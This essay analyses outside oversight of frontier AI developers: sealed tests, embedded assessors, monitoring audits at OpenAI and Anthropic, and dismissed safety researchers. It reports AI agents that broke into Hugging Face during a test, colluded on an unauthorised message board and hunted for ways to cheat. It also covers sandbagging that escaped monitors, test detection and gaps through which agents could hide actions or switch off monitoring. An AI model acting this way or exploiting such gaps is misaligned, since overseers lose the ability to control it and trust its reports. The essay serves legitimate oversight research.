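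Although enclaves can't reveal intentions, they could make a refusal to be tested more informative. In the earlier example, a refusal to hand over weights lowered an overseer's trust only from 0.60 to 0.50, because many benign developers feared theft. Suppose a reliable enclave removed most of that fear, and only 10 per cent of benign developers but 60 per cent of hostile ones would still refuse. A refusal would then lower trust to 0.20, while consent would raise it to 0.77. A developer may still have good reasons to refuse, because the technology can't yet protect the largest models and has hardly been tried.

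### Whether a check has changed a decision

The participants in the two pilots do not mention any regulator, customer or government that changed a decision because of the results. The first pilot could hardly have had that effect, as nobody was deciding anything about GPT-2. In the second, AVERI's findings went to Google in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google acted on them. With so few trials, the lack of reported influence is weak evidence against the method.

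NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the research to inform voluntary standards. MINT Research reports that Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028, which would give auditors a reason to ask for this kind of access.

Technical protection may also fail to resolve the real disagreement. In September 2026 Anthropic, a partner in the first pilot, declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The decision caused concern in the British government, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). An enclave might have helped if Anthropic was worried about its secrets, but not if it was worried about delay or about what the institute would do with a bad result.

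A test is more likely to affect a decision if the two sides agree beforehand what each result will mean. In the example above, the institute and the developer could agree that a score below 975 would postpone the release. A model that refused 98 per cent of such questions would score 970 or lower only about 2 per cent of the time, so the developer could not easily blame a score that low on bad luck. It could still argue that the questions were unfair, but it would already have signed the rules of the test.

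## Outside assessors inside AI companies

With a sealed test, assessors can answer only the questions that both sides agreed on beforehand. An accident investigator doesn't yet know what to ask, and has to read records, talk to staff and follow up whatever looks odd. In an embedded assessment, outsiders do this inside the company, with access close to an employee's. AI developers had hardly tried it before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

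### What the investigators saw at OpenAI

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board that the agents had used without permission, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The investigators also talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

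OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which could easily have missed agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR tested the larger set by drawing 100 messages at random and checking whether it included the agents that wrote them. If OpenAI had held back the agents behind 5 per cent of the messages, the sample would have had a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one of those agents' messages. METR concluded that it had the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, though many transcripts had small gaps. Because OpenAI also supplied the messages, this test could not have exposed a missing part of the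 board.

The investigators could not question the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could ask for data but not search the company's systems. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed questions did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or whether the planned repairs would be enough. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and ideally to remove parts of the data and see how the model's behaviour changed.

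OpenAI added one question of its own, about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The company has an interest in the answer, because a badly designed test would shift some of the blame away from it. The question was still fair. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

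The three investigators could not read so many transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it deliberately.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, some of them after recognising that it lay outside their task. The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. METR's account gave outsiders a view of these motives by quoting the agents' reasoning directly, up to OpenAI's limit of thirty excerpts. OpenAI's own report included almost no such quotations, but it described the earlier and later incidents that METR had not examined. METR did not see OpenAI's report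 before publication or agree to check it. Because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work, agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the visit. METR stated that the report omitted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. It also admitted that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgment calls, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers have more reason to be careful with the report's tone and emphasis than with its facts.

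### The pledges and GovAI's design

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to admitting embedded assessors regardless of what its competitors did. He argued that outsiders need them to verify that developers follow their own safety practices. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). His pledge of employee-like access went further than the outside audits in the White House accord later that month. It was also specific enough that a breach would be publicly visible, because anyone can ask whether an assessor may read internal messages or approach engineers at their desks.

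Nine days later GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a design for such arrangements. The paper sets out seven questions that a developer and an assessor should settle before starting. It focuses on the developer's own use of its models, because agents inside a company often work with fewer restrictions than the public version and can reach more sensitive systems.

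| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can reach, and whether models behave as intended | All of these, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed time, a flexible time, or continuously | Continuously |
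| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | All the time, with a special investigation after a serious incident |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed in advance, with reasons for any refusal of access |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, under the assessor's editorial control |
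| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

Charnock and colleagues want a continuous presence because developers change their models and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. A continuous presence would also help with the commitment problem in the inspection game, since an overseer whose staff already work on site does not have to keep deciding whether another visit is worthwhile.

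Their case that the method works depends largely on two brief trials. One was the investigation at OpenAI. In the other, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The researcher found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that monitors were much less likely to look at it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed the flaw.

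None of the seven questions gives an assessor the power to stop anything. A report about a dangerous model helps only if whoever receives it is able and willing to delay the release. At OpenAI that could be the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. The group adds that nobody outside knows when or why it asked.

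### Testing a developer's claims

An assessor with a company's whole history in front of her needs somewhere to start. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, begins with claims that the developer wants others to believe. In its first assessment at OpenAI, agreed in November, it is examining four claims about "subversion", meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them from the agreement:

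1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

The last claim supports the two before it, because a model that can hide its reasoning could pass every test and leave a clean record of internal use. Assessors can check the first claim against training records, which a model can't change by behaving well. If Apollo found that training had rewarded subversion, the same good test results would be weaker evidence.

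OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended ways to design tests that measure what they are supposed to. In November 2026 the company added that each assessment starts from an agreed scope, and that assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". Under this rule, an assessor may have to persuade OpenAI that she needs a file before she can open it, while an employee can open one because something about it seems strange.

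OpenAI's rules on publication are less clear. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews drafts only to protect confidential or risky information, never to influence the conclusions. But when METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. A lawyer might check only for confidential information, but requiring approval from communications staff suggests that OpenAI also cares how the findings look.

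### One claim worked through

Suppose a developer states that its monitors cover all internal use. The monitors are programs, often AI models, that read what agents do and flag anything harmful. An assessor would first have to agree with the developer on what counts as internal use, for example whether it includes agents in training, agents in safety tests, and helpers that an agent starts by itself. In its March trial, METR found that Anthropic's monitoring missed such helpers entirely.

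The assessor then needs a list of everything that ran. She should take it from records of computing use rather than from the monitoring system, because a run that the monitors missed will also be missing from their logs. She could then draw runs at random from the computing records and check whether a monitor covered each one. As in the search for rare refusals by Claude, she would need to check about 3,000 runs to be fairly sure of finding a gap that affects one run in a thousand.

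A single unmonitored run disproves a developer's claim that it monitors all runs. The developer could instead claim to monitor at least 99.9 per cent, but that may still leave a dangerous gap. If a company runs ten million agent tasks a month, up to 10,000 would be unmonitored, more than eight times the number of agents on the message board in July.

OpenAI reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic, according to Charnock and colleagues, but its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. In a separate trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from agents using models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The remaining 6 to 25 per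 cent is at least 60 times OpenAI's figure. The two figures may describe different kinds of traffic or different dates, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI misled anyone, but an outsider who saw only OpenAI's figure would have been far too confident in its monitoring.

Random sampling can't reveal a gap in monitoring that appears only when an agent looks for one, so the assessor also has to try to evade the monitors herself. METR and Redwood tried this and found a method agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions, along with two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents.

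Monitors could still miss harmful acts even if they covered all traffic. In tests by METR that Charnock and colleagues cite, monitors detected an average of 52 per cent of harmful acts without access to an agent's reasoning and 80 per cent with it. A system that covered 94 per cent of traffic and detected 80 per cent of the harmful acts in it would miss about a quarter of all harmful acts.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the trial. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and this time METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose what OpenAI removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the investigators had not verified this.

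Some secrecy is sensible here, because attackers, and perhaps future agents, could use an exact description of a gap to exploit it. Publishing the estimated percentage of coverage doesn't carry that risk. The assessor and developer could agree that the assessor alone decides when to publish the estimate and how she made it, but that she withholds the details of a gap until she has confirmed the repair.

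### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

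Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They asked the company to keep working with outside assessors and warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

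OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone, including the three, for raising safety concerns. It said that it generally keeps employment matters private, and that it agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models. It also promised that within weeks it would announce contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reprints the statement.

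Both accounts of the dismissals involve contact with outsiders. The researchers had also criticised the company openly before they lost their jobs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The post is some evidence in the company's favour, since it suggests that OpenAI tolerated his criticism at the time, but OpenAI could have become less tolerant before the dismissals.

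Outsiders cannot tell what information the researchers shared, whether a written rule forbade it, or whether OpenAI had overlooked the same conduct in others. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule against people it already wants to remove. OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence either way. Suppose 80 per cent of employers with a good case would say as little, and 95 per cent of employers using a pretext would do the same. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of a pretext only from 50 to 54 per cent.

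An independent lawyer could examine the messages, the policy and OpenAI's treatment of similar cases, and report only whether the company had applied its rules evenly, but no such finding is public. A court case might also bring out such facts, as Anthropic's did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Uncertainty about the dismissals still did damage. Mowshowitz, who has long criticised OpenAI, observed that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports Balesni's account of former colleagues who feared that the company would search their phones for messages to outside groups. Balesni has an interest in the dispute, and the colleagues are anonymous. But an embedded assessor depends on staff to mention problems she hasn't asked about, and they may stop if they think a colleague lost his job for being too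 open. OpenAI can lose that candour even if the dismissals were justified, much as the agents in the experiments on control gave less when they felt distrusted. It could limit the loss by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an assessor.

### Contracts and access up to December 2026

Anthropic's first embedded assessor was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. By mid-October Anthropic had also given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to what its own risk-assessment staff have. It encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on similar risks. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, such as customer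 data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Only METR has an arrangement close to GovAI's design. Anthropic has created three tiers of assessor, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the week in which California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz quotes most of the terms:

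| Assessor | Subject | Length or extent | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | First phase covers that run only; a broader check of monitoring depends on further agreement | Terms of publication not clear |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
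| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

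These agreements are evidence against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut ties with METR. But they fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz notes that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that nobody is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Before he left, Balesni watched assessors negotiate over small improvements in access and wondered why they had to after Altman's public promise. All three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from that promise.

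OpenAI could answer that it called this a first phase, that assessors get source code and training data they could not see in an ordinary test, and that nobody has yet worked out how to run such visits. It presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and they plausibly meet those commitments. A company might well begin this way whether it intended to build up to employee-like access or hoped people would forget the September promise, so the terms of the next phase will be better evidence of its intentions than those of the first.

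The findings published by December came from earlier visits: the March trial at Anthropic, the Hugging Face investigation and the summer trial of OpenAI's monitoring. METR was also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations. Apollo's four months would run into 2027, so an overseer cannot infer anything about what Apollo is finding from the lack of results by December.

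### Objections

Giving outside assessors access to a company does not show that its systems are safe. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The trials suggest that even one person can find serious flaws quickly, which is very useful to the developer but less reassuring to an overseer interpreting a clean report. If assessors have time to examine 15 per cent of a company's systems, and there is an even chance that a serious flaw exists somewhere, finding nothing should lower that chance only to 46 per cent. Assessors should therefore publish what they did not examine as well as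 what they did.

The tests may also be weak. Redwood Research describes two ways to show that an alignment test would catch a badly behaved model. Testers can check whether the model can fool the test, or plant bad behaviour in a similar model and see whether the test detects it. Redwood argues that current work of both kinds does not strongly support the claim that these tests would catch such a model. Embedded assessors can at least improve on this by planting faults in a developer's real systems and recording how many the developer finds.

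Assessors' financial ties to developers are a more familiar worry. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of assessors has argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from developers for such work, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo Research excludes staff who have a financial interest in the company under assessment. These rules help with personal conflicts of interest but do less to limit a developer's power to choose a lenient assessor next time.

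Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone can't disqualify an assessment. If every large developer paid into a common fund and a regulator assigned the assessors, developers would no longer pay their assessors directly or choose them. Until then, overseers can learn something from a developer's choice of assessor. A company that expected to look bad would be less likely to admit an assessor known for publishing unfavorable findings and give up the right to block publication.

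Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This would make agreeing to an assessment less frightening, but it would also let a company hide a bad result. The remedy is to announce every assessment at the start, so that outsiders can see if a developer withdraws. If 5 per cent of benign developers and 50 per cent of hostile ones would withdraw, a withdrawal would cut the odds that the developer was benign to a tenth of what they were before. Few companies would want to send that signal.

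An assessor who stays for years may come to see the company's problems as its staff do. She may also hold back to keep her access, and METR's admission about its drafting shows that this pressure exists even on a six-day visit. Rotating staff and using several organisations would reduce the pressure, but few people are qualified, and every newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

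Developers have the opposite worry, that an assessor will carry their secrets to a rival. Arms inspections involve the same trade-off between transparency and security, and working on site eases it. In the summer trial at OpenAI, the investigators had escorts and used company devices that never left the premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest making assessors wait before joining a competitor, as the United States makes some senior bank examiners wait before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. They argue that with strict enough rules, an assessor could be less of a risk in some respects than an employee, who may be free to join a rival directly.

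A developer may also fear that the findings could be used against it in court. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. A company that voluntarily admits assessors creates documents of this kind, so it may face more legal risk than one that refuses them. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers largely have to accept the risk of bad findings, since the purpose is assurance. That is right about reputation, but as long as assessment is voluntary, accepting the risk leaves a careful company worse off in court than a secretive one. A law requiring assessments of all large developers would remove this disadvantage.

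The hardest objection is that some models can detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless in a test and behave differently afterwards. Charnock and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that its model Astra, when told to do badly on a test, could do so in ways that escaped even monitors designed to catch this. Apollo proposes deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, which may show signs that it has detected a possible test even if its written output never mentions one.

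Embedded assessors can also read the records of real work. An agent fixing a bug in the company's software has less reason to think it is being tested than it would in an evaluation. Those records still cover only what the monitors captured under the company's present tools and restrictions, and the next model may behave differently in the same job. Accidents in training can also weaken this evidence. At Anthropic, a technical error made the model's reward depend partly on its private reasoning in 8 per cent of one set of training episodes, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. Assessors present during training could notice such a mistake, whereas those who arrived for a test before release might trust the reasoning more than they should.
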